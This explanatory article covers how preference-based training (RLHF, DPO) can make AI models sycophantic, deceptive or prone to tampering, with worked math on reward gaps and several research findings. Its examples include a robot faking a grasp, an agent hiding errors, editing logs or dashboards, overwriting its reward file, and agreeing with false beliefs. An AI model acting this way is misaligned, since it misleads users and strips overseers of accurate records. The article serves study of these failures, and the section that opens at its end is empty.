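# Sycophancy and deception in AI models trained on human preferences

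## How models are trained on human preferences, and where the preferences fall short

Preference-based training adjusts an AI model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used to build ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chat assistants. The method lets people train a model toward goals they can recognise but cannot easily write down, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. But it rewards outputs for winning approval, and people sometimes approve of poor work. A model trained this way may flatter people or agree with their mistakes (sycophancy), mislead them about its work (deception), or alter the records and feedback they use to judge it (tampering).

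### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. At the end of this stage, the model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with a jumble of executive orders, treaties and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained further, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and preference-based training is one part of it.

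The modern method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a scoring function to the answers and trained the program to score higher on it. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. OpenAI's post on the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a scoring rule for the backflip by hand, and the backflip it produced was less elegant.

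In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and set the pattern that later developers adapted. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, the language model generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full GPT-3.

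### How choices become scores

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs one number instead of text. To fit it, they need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater chooses response A over response B depend only on how much higher A's score is than B's. With r for the score and exp for the exponential function:

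P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, raters choose each one 50% of the time. They choose the higher-scoring response about 55% of the time when the difference is 0.2, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. To fit a reward model, developers start with the raters' choices and adjust the scores until those choices are as probable as possible under the formula.

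Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The scores therefore show how responses compare with each other, but not whether the best one is good. The formula also doesn't separate errors that raters share from real differences in quality. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless slips by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, but this doesn't correct for a shared bias. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, its fitted score comes out 0.2 higher, just as it would if flattery made the response that much better.

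### Reward against distance from the starting model

If training pursued the score alone, it would push the language model toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate, including text unlike anything the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the model that maximises:

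average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: a larger β makes distance cheaper and pushes the model harder toward high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. (They attach β to the penalty itself, so that in their notation a larger β means less pressure.)

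This problem has an exact solution, which practical algorithms approximate. The trained model multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and their scores are 0.2 apart, then at β = 1 the trained model gives the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. At β = 10, it does so about 88% of the time. A slight majority among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model. The penalty limits how far the model moves, whether or not the move is an improvement.

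Developers can also select for higher scores without retraining the model. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the starting model and keep the one with the highest score. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a separate reward model is not necessary. In the ideal solution, the reward of a response is tied to how much its probability has risen above the starting model's, so that rise can stand in for the reward. One unknown term remains, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the response the rater chose relative to the one they rejected, with the largest adjustments where the model's implied scores put the two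 in the wrong order. The method is simpler and takes less computation, but it depends on the raters just as much. A bias in their comparisons reaches the language model directly instead of passing through a reward model first.

A language model can also act as the rater, comparing two responses under a written rubric, and developers can use its judgements alongside human ones or in place of them. This makes comparisons cheap, but the process still depends on human judgement. People write the rubric, and developers have often already trained the judging model on human feedback, so it may well carry over the biases of the people who gave that feedback.

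### Three gaps between preferences and what people want

A rater's choice between two responses is imperfect evidence of what people want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys many difficulties. Three matter most here: raters have biases, they see only part of the model's work, and the model can influence them.

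The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement may average out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share will not, and a preference for responses that agree with the user appears to be one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses on 23 features, and measured which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances of being chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. That is a small effect on any one choice,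 but five points already correspond to the score difference of 0.2 in the example above, which strong optimisation can enlarge.

Developers' instructions to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers described as what they really cared about. Other people had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what those people meant.

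Early research on simulated robots gives the clearest example of the raters' partial view. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat picture in which they could not easily judge depth, so they approved the pose, and their approval became reward for it. Even careful raters could have made this mistake. For other simulated robots in the same line of work, Christiano and colleagues instructed raters to decide only on events they witnessed in the clip. The researchers solved the grasping problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth visible. The robot need not have had any representation of the raters, let alone an intention to fool them. Trial and error over many movements, with reward for those that looked right, would be enough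 to produce the pose.

Language assistants can do work unseen in many more places. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that users rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it drew on. They also construct a simple example in which an assistant installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them away from the screen. A rater who takes a log without errors as a sign of success will prefer a run that hides an error to one that shows it, and training on that preference favours hiding errors. Lack of time or attention can have a similar effect even when raters can see everything. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people who checked model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

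The third difficulty is that a model's responses can change the rater, while formal descriptions of preference-based training usually assume that the rater stays the same. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained on preferences can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this confidence can earn them better ratings. They argue that training rewards a model for misleading people wherever it can trick them into giving positive feedback. Lang and colleagues go further and imagine an AI system that manages a person's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing, so that the owner judges the system by its own reports. They exclude such cases from their mathematics by assuming that what the rater observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on the model's actions.

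The robot hand would have had this kind of influence if it had turned the camera away or persuaded the raters that a near miss counted as a grasp, but it did neither. Exploiting a rater's partial view is not always so easy to separate from influencing the rater. A confident tone does both, because it works best on a rater who cannot check the answer.

Of these three gaps, shared biases lead most directly to sycophancy, partial views to concealment and false impressions, and influence over raters to manipulation and tampering. Casper and colleagues class biased raters and partial views as tractable problems, which developers could reasonably address by improving RLHF. Adding the white lines to the robot's scene was a fix of this kind. They class people's capacity to be misled as a fundamental problem, meaning that a full solution would need a method other than RLHF, though they call the distinction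 between tractable and fundamental problems a soft one.

### Other sources of a model's behaviour

Human preferences are only one of the signals used to train current models. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning on sample answers, preference-based training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic test, such as a check of a mathematical answer, supplies the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at large scale on automatic tests, then combined them with preference-based reward models in a final stage. In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. Developers also write principles for how a model should behave and have AI judges apply them. The makers of the leading models do not publish their full recipes. A fault in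 a deployed model therefore need not come from human preferences. In 2023, Casper and colleagues observed that sycophancy already appears in models without preference-based training, and considered it unclear how much of it RLHF causes. A badly written test can also reward wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues treat this as a failure to specify the test correctly, whereas a systematic bias in a reward model learned from comparisons reflects the feedback behind it. To trace a fault to the raters, researchers need to examine the comparisons themselves, or the same model before and after preference-based training.

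## What separates sycophancy, deception and tampering

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair software, and one test still fails. If the programmer remarks that the software now works, the agent can agree. It can also write a summary that leaves out the failed test, delete the failure from the test log, or gradually weaken the programmer's desire for tested software. Any of these actions might earn a good rating, but each changes something different, and researchers have separate names for them.

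### Four things a model can change

When the agent agrees, it changes only its own answer. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a person when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The incomplete summary is deception because it changes what the programmer believes about the work. Deleting the failure from the log is tampering, which means altering the records, instruments or feedback that people base their judgement on, so that their judgement no longer matches the facts. Wearing down the programmer's wish for tests is manipulation, because it changes a person's beliefs, feelings or wishes by means that bypass their judgement. Openly arguing that the test was out of date would be ordinary persuasion, because the programmer could weigh the argument.

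Sycophancy, deception and tampering leave a person with progressively less to check the model against. A programmer who hears a sycophantic answer may have the test result on another screen. One who reads the incomplete summary can still open the log. Once the agent has edited the log, the programmer has to run the test again, and a programmer who no longer cares about tests has no reason to do so. A failure that is easier to check can still be more harmful. For example, agreeing with a patient about a wrong dose can do more damage than altering a log that nobody reads.

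The order doesn't sort models by motive either, because a model that pursues approval could use any of the four means, and so could a model with quite different aims. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 analogy of saints, sycophants and schemers, which describes sycophants as people who "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". That could include writing a false summary or editing a log. Scheming, which means behaving well under training or testing to pursue other aims later, is also a matter of motive, and a schemer may give honest answers for a long time.

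Tampering can affect the sources people learn from, such as logs, dashboards, test results, news reports and AI assistants. An agent that falsifies a log, for example, misleads the people who read it. Tampering can also affect the feedback a model learns from, such as ratings, comparisons, and the reward models or automatic tests that stand in for them. If an agent overwrites the file holding its own score, it changes what training rewards, even if nobody ever opens the file. A single act can do both when raters rely on a source the model has altered. A rater who consults a falsified dashboard gives sincere but mistaken feedback, and the model then learns from it.

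In software, deception and tampering can be hard to tell apart. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a software assistant hides error messages. They treat this as deceptive inflation, in which a model gains reward by increasing how much the rater overestimates its performance. Their mathematics rules out any direct influence on what the rater sees, but an engineer might reasonably say that the assistant tampered with the log. The classification depends on whether the error messages are considered part of the work or part of the instrument for judging it.

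### Rival definitions of sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" comes from ancient Greek and historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) points out that this sense assumes a human motive. Most AI researchers have dropped the motive from their definitions. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026), a review of 70 papers, treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs because researchers usually cannot observe intent.

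Shapira and colleagues give the narrowest and most exact definition. They let A(x, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly a response y endorses the stance that a prompt x conveys. A model's sycophancy is then:

S(model) = average of A(x, y) over prompts x with a false stance and the model's responses y

If the model fully endorses the user's false belief in 30 of 100 such responses and corrects it in the rest, S is 0.3. The user can imply the belief without stating it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. The definition excludes mistakes the model makes when the user has shown no stance. A records agreement but not the reason for it, so a model that has learned the same false belief as the user gets the same score as one that has learned the correct answer but agrees anyway. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*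 by first asking each question neutrally and keeping only the questions the model answers correctly.

Agreement can also be wrong when the user's claim is not strictly false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which covers agreement with claims, preferences and users' assessments of themselves. Its automated grader labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. The grader then places the response on a seven-step scale that runs from strong challenge through neutrality and omission to explicit validation, and flags responses that fail to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Agreeing with a valid claim is not a fault, but strongly challenging one is a separate fault, which the paper calls inappropriate pushback.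 The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The labellers were all authors of the paper, so the result shows that an automated grader can follow their rule, but not that other people would classify the responses the same way.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, which need not involve a claim. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model can preserve it excessively by affirming what the user has done, or by avoiding correction and firm advice. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. GPT-4o commended the user's intention to clean up, while a human reply on Reddit said that visitors to parks without bins are expected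 to take their rubbish home. On open-ended requests for advice, the eight models tested offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%.

These numbers show that the models were more accommodating than people, but calling them excessively accommodating requires a standard, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human advice as the correct answer. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a competing test, objects that their measure, ELEPHANT, counts warmth toward sycophancy. *FIGS* tested this with deliberately cold replies that avoided everything ELEPHANT's three scorers look for. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the competing test's check on whether a reply acknowledges feelings to a suitable degree. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) takes a position in between. It does not require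 a factual error for sycophancy, but it counts warmth, empathy and agreement only when they compromise independent judgement.

The choice of definition can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. In their survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly agreed that deferring to a user's claims is sycophantic, whether openly or through selective framing. For behaviour directed at the user as a person, they counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic but were divided over softened feedback and a deferential tone.

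A user's opinion can also be evidence. If a user says that their pharmacist gave a different dose, a model that revises its answer may be reasoning well. *BASIL* (2025) makes this objection to tests that only count how often a model changes its answer. Ye and colleagues describe an alternative, in which a change is sycophantic only to the extent that it exceeds the change an ideal reasoner would make by applying the rules of probability to the same evidence. This works for questions without a known answer, but researchers have to decide what an ideal reasoner would have concluded, which is often also open to dispute.

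### Deception and the dispute over intent

A dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this is too broad, since even a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving. The traditional philosophical definition is narrower and requires intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

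In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception without reference to intent, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematically" excludes chance errors, and the requirement of another outcome excludes systems that aim at accuracy but sometimes miss. Park and colleagues say explicitly that, by this definition, even the simulated robot with its false grasp deceived its raters. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), draws on the study of deception in animals and requires that the false belief benefit the system.

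Ward and colleagues (2023) add intent, which they assess without looking inside the system. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), which builds on this approach, defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. It infers intent from what an agent would do if circumstances changed. In its example, a defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an opponent decides whether to attack after seeing it defend or retreat. The defender's best policy is always to defend, so that it looks strong even when it is weak. If the opponent were never going to attack, the defender would defend when strong and retreat when weak, which is the honest policy. The bluff disappears when there is no attack to prevent, so preventing the attack was the reason for it. For a chatbot, the corresponding question is whether it would still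 accept the user's mistake if approval were guaranteed either way.

Park and colleagues defend their broader definition on practical grounds. Some philosophers hold that any AI system with sufficiently complex patterns of behaviour has beliefs and goals, while others hold that it must also have mental representations of a particular kind. Critics in computer science argue that language models only play roles, or predict words without understanding them. Park and colleagues reply that their definition works on all of these views. For instance, a model that only plays roles can play a deceptive one, and the people who deal with it still end up with false beliefs.

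This broad definition groups together behaviours that need different remedies. Park and colleagues count a model as deceptive when it repeats common misconceptions because it learned to imitate human writing. Better training data could stop that, just as the lines drawn in the robot's scene stopped the false grasp. An agent that meant to mislead people could look for another way after someone blocked the first. Park's definition is good enough for deciding whether people need protection, but whether the model intended to create the false belief matters for predicting what it will do after a fix.

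A speaker can also be indifferent to the truth, which falls between honest error and intended deceit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech bullshit in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't check what is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this idea to language models and proposes an index of how indifferent a model's statements are to the truth. Indifference can still amount to deception on some philosophers' definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces a woman that it is. If the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her on these definitions, although he never believed his statement was false.

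*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF builds indifference to truth into models, because raters' preferences for fluency, helpfulness and tone do not reflect whether a response is true. This is too strong as a general claim. Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose a response if it was truthful, so training on such choices rewards accuracy to some extent, at least where raters can recognise it. Indifference is more plausible for statements that raters cannot check.

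### Five hard cases

Three further questions help separate similar cases. The first is whether the model internally represents the truth. If it does, researchers might detect the failure by comparing its output with its internal state. Park and colleagues propose such "lie detectors" as a remedy for both sycophancy and strategic deception. The second is whether the model misleads the user or the rater, because a false belief affects training only if it is held by someone whose judgement is used as a training signal. A user who clicks a rating button is both user and rater. The third is whether better information would undo the harm.

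| Case | What the model changes | Does it represent the truth? | Whom does it mislead? | Would better information undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows that 17 × 24 = 408 but accepts the user's 418 | Its answer | Yes | The user | Yes, a calculator is enough |
| It praises a poem that it rates as weak | Its answer | Yes, if its rating is stable | The user | Partly, since readers may disagree about the poem |
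| Its summary omits a failed test | The reader's belief about the work | Usually | The user, the rater or both | Yes, while the log is intact |
| It alters a dashboard | The instrument | Usually | Everyone who relies on the dashboard | Only if it comes from another source |
| Training left it sincerely mistaken | Nothing, since it answers as it would anyone | No | The user, and any rater who trusts it | For the user, yes, but the model needs retraining |

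The model that accepts 418 is sycophantic under all the definitions above, but it is less clear whether it also deceives. The traditional definition of deception requires causing a new false belief, and the user already believed 418 was correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to that definition is that one can also deceive people by causing them to persist in a false belief. If the definition is amended to include such cases, a model that deliberately confirms 418 deceives the user.

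Vennemeyer and colleagues used sums and simple facts to look inside the network for evidence that a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one produced almost the same pattern of activity. In the middle layers, the two could be told apart almost perfectly with a simple measure. The network therefore carries information about the difference, even though the words of agreement may be identical. This doesn't show that the model gives in knowingly. On these questions it almost never accepted a false claim until the researchers altered its internal activity to make it do so, and they leave open how the difference relates to honesty and deception.

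Nobody can look up whether a poem is good, so Shapira's measure applies only if the poet has conveyed a false belief about it. Bhattacharjee's definition covers a poet's inflated view of their own work, and Cheng's covers praise for a poet who has expressed no view. To find out whether the model rates the poem as weak, a researcher could present it as a stranger's work and ask for a score. Praise that contradicts the score resembles a white lie, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a husband who says a new dress looks good when he finds it ugly. Under the traditional definition, such lies are deceptive even when they are kind. If the model praises only the poem's one good line, everything it says is true, but the praise could still be a palter, which is what philosophers call a true statement intended to mislead. Correcting the model's agreement in the arithmetic case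 may not change how it praises poems, because Vennemeyer and colleagues could raise or lower either praise or agreement with little effect on the other.

A summary that omits a failed test may contain no false sentence and address none of the user's opinions, so it is hard to call sycophantic. Deception doesn't require a statement, but philosophers disagree about whether merely keeping someone ignorant is enough. Whether the omission deceives depends largely on what the reader infers. If a report lists the tests that passed, omitting a failure suggests that there were none, so the reader forms a false belief. The reader is uninformed but not mistaken if the agent leaves out the failure when asked only which files it changed. The omission could also be an accident, since a model may lose a detail from a long log. Checking many summaries would help to settle this, because a careless model should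 omit successes about as readily as failures.

Altering a dashboard is tampering only if it makes the readings less accurate, so repairing a broken gauge does not count. Tampering does not always deceive. If an agent announces that it has locked the error count at zero, nobody who hears this will believe the count, but the team has still lost its means of monitoring the system. If the agent keeps quiet, the dashboard misleads even people who have never interacted with the agent, including those who would have used the dashboard to check the agent's summary. If the error count also serves as the agent's reward, the same edit corrupts its training.

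The last model gives a false answer that it internally represents as true. Suppose that its raters shared a false belief about medicine and rewarded answers that repeated it, until the model gave the same wrong answer to everyone. This is an error of competence, not sycophancy, because the model isn't adapting to the user, although Shapira's score would still rise whenever a user happened to share the mistake. Under definitions that require intent, the model does not deceive, because it represents its answer as true, though some philosophers allow that people can deceive by mistake. Park's definition could also include the case, since training optimized for approval rather than truth. But a lie detector, one of the remedies that Park and colleagues propose, would then fail, because the model's answer matches its internal representation.

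### Whether sycophancy is a kind of deception

Park and colleagues class sycophancy as deception because a sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true, which leads to false beliefs. Ye and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2026) do the same because sycophantic responses may lead users to form false beliefs. The arithmetic case supports this view. The model has the right answer but gives the wrong one, leaving the user worse informed than a frank reply would. Doing this to please the user does not excuse it, just as it would not excuse a person.

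*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), by contrast, draws on research into human flattery and treats flattery as related to deception but distinct from it. Deception centres on fabricating information or deliberately creating false beliefs, whereas flattery does not always rely on outright falsehoods. Some sycophancy may produce no false belief. A model can endorse a user's grievance without asserting any fact, and a poet may enjoy praise without believing it. Park and colleagues concede that sycophancy is a less clear case than strategic deception, since the model may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs.

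The two also earn approval differently. A user who likes agreement rewards it directly, and the user's false belief may be only a by-product. Omitting a test earns approval only if the reader believes that nothing failed. The model then succeeds through the false belief, which is closer to what Ward and colleagues mean by intent. This difference can disappear in a long exchange. If the user begins to doubt 418 and the model invents a reason to trust it, the model now depends on the false belief in that case too.

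Sycophancy and deception therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. A sycophantic answer is also deceptive in Park's sense when it is part of a systematic pattern of creating or sustaining false beliefs to win approval. Stricter definitions also require that the model not believe the answer is true and that it intend the person to believe it. Most sycophancy experiments cannot show how large the overlap is because, as Ye and colleagues observe, they score what the model says and do not measure what the user believes afterwards.

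## Why optimising for approval increases agreement

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model trained on their choices. Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when training amplifies a preference for agreement in this way, and when the same training makes a model agree less.

In one test prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can, which is wrong. Suppose the starting model agrees with this user in 30% of its responses and corrects them in the other 70%. Suppose also that raters comparing an agreeing response with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 55% of the time, and that the responses are otherwise equal in quality.

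### How a small gap becomes a large change

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 55–45 split into a score difference equal to the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. This reward gap is the average score of responses that endorse the false belief minus the average score of responses that correct it. For simplicity, we can score corrections as 0 and agreeing responses as 0.2.

Training weights each response by exp(β × reward). At β = 5, that weight is exp(0) = 1 for a correction and exp(5 × 0.2) = 2.72 for an agreeing response. The trained model's rate of agreement is therefore:

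(0.30 × 2.72) / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.54

Agreement rises from 30% to 54%. The 54% figure is close to the raters' 55% only by coincidence, since agreement would be 76% at β = 10. If raters had instead preferred the correction by 55 to 45, agreement at β = 5 would have fallen to about 14%.

In this calculation, training changes only how often the model gives each response. Agreement can increase as long as the model sometimes agreed with the user before training, even if it doesn't produce new kinds of flattery or represent what the user would like to hear.

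Shapira and colleagues prove a general version that holds for any starting model and any set of scores. With A equal to 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correction:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

Cov stands for covariance, which here is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than corrections. In the muscle example, dividing the covariance of 0.36 by the average weight of 1.52 gives the increase of 0.24. Both quantities come from the starting model's responses, so a developer could in principle predict the direction of the change before training. The result also holds if A is replaced by any other measurable property of a response, such as its length.

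The formula becomes simpler under weak optimisation pressure. When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in agreement is approximately:

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the starting rate of agreement. Neither p nor 1 − p can be negative, so agreement on a prompt rises if the reward gap is positive and falls if the gap is negative. The size of the change also depends on how close p is to one half. With equal gaps, agreement changes about 25 times as much on a prompt where the starting model agrees half the time as on one where it agrees 1% of the time.

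### Which comparisons create the gap

Two responses to the muscle question can both agree with the user, both correct the user, or do one of each. When both agree or both correct, the reward model learns only which kind of agreement or correction raters prefer. It can learn to reward one group more than the other only from mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the reward gap equals the average of ln(q/(1 − q)) over mixed pairs, where q is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing response.

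The bias that matters is therefore a preference for whatever the user believes, not for one side of a debate. Raters with this bias would reward a model for telling one user that a policy works and another that it fails. Balancing the dataset between the two opinions wouldn't help, because the reward model could still learn to favour agreement. In three datasets of real human preferences, however, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred responses were only modestly more agreeable than the rejected ones.

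Raters do not always follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires their choices to fit on a single scale. Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample with circular preferences, in which raters usually prefer response B to D, D to C, and C to B. The raters' average lean on mixed pairs is toward agreement (0.32), but the best-fitting scores have a slightly negative gap (−0.07). Shapira and colleagues also prove that a large enough lean guarantees a positive gap even when the formula fits poorly, but the condition is strict. If win rates range from 10% to 90%, a lean of 0.2 guarantees a positive gap only when the fitted probabilities are wrong by less than about two percentage points on average.

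### Why the highest scores decide under strong pressure

The reward gap is an average, so a few extreme responses can change it a lot. Suppose that nine in ten of the agreeing responses about muscle still beat a correction 55% of the time, but the tenth gives such an absurd explanation that it wins only 5% of the time. Odds of 5 to 95 correspond to a score of −2.94. The average score of the agreeing responses is then 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so the reward gap now favours correction.

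Under very weak pressure, agreement falls only slightly, from 30% to 29.8%. By β = 5 it rises to about 51%, nearly as high as it would have been without the absurd responses. This happens because exp(β × reward) grows rapidly for high scores but can never fall below zero for low ones. At β = 5, an absurd response has a weight of less than a millionth, so it almost disappears from the model's output, and making it even worse would have almost no further effect. The other agreeing responses, with their weight of 2.72, still outweigh the corrections. The low scores reduce the average reward for agreeing, but under strong optimisation the outcome depends mostly on the best responses in each group.

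The same effect can favour truthful responses. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which agreement has the higher average score but a few corrections score better than any agreeing response. Suppose every agreeing response to the muscle question scores 0.2, while one correction in twenty is excellent and scores 1, and the other corrections score 0. Agreement rises to about 33% at β = 1, then falls to 12% at β = 5 as the excellent corrections come to make up most of the responses.

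| Scores of the responses | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 0.15 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement preferred 55 to 45 | 0.2 | 30.6% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| Correction preferred 55 to 45 | −0.2 | 29.4% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| One agreeing response in ten is absurd | −0.11 | 29.8% | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| One correction in twenty is excellent | 0.15 | 30.5% | 33% | 12% | Under 1% |

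Counting how often agreement wins can therefore be misleading. With the absurd responses included, agreement wins exactly half of the mixed pairs, yet strong pressure favours it. Shapira and colleagues also prove that agreement can win almost every mixed pair and still have a negative reward gap if its rare losses are lopsided enough.

The top of the range matters even more in best-of-N sampling, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the original muscle example, 30% of responses agree, and each scores slightly higher than every correction. The best of four responses therefore agrees unless all four are corrections, which raises the agreement rate to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, however small the gap in scores. Real reward models score less uniformly, so the scores of agreeing responses and corrections overlap, and agreement rises more slowly.

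### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward gaps favour agreement in practice. They used prompts in which a user either adds a mistaken guess to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer to one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

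The three reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction scored higher on the majority of prompts, so weak optimisation against these reward models should make a model more truthful on most of the questions.

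The instructions could have influenced the result. The one for agreement told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, which probably made its responses more confident and encouraging, and reward models may score that style higher whatever the content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the questions also fit the theory poorly. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief.

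Style is less of a concern in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested four recent reward models and one older one. Each model was tested only on questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model had the highest rate, but one of the recent ones reached 58%. Since each model had already ranked the correct answer first, an inability to identify it doesn't explain the change.

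Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by sign, drew new responses from a different language model, and selected the highest-scoring response out of N. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one, as the theory predicts. Some match was expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the gap came from responses that one model wrote on instruction, and it still predicted whether selection would raise or lower agreement among another model's ordinary responses.

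They also compared that second model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which agreed with users' mistakes more often across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because most of the measured gaps favoured correction. Agreement could have risen only if the positive gaps had larger effects or the reward used in training differed from the ones in the test.

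### Where real training departs from the theory

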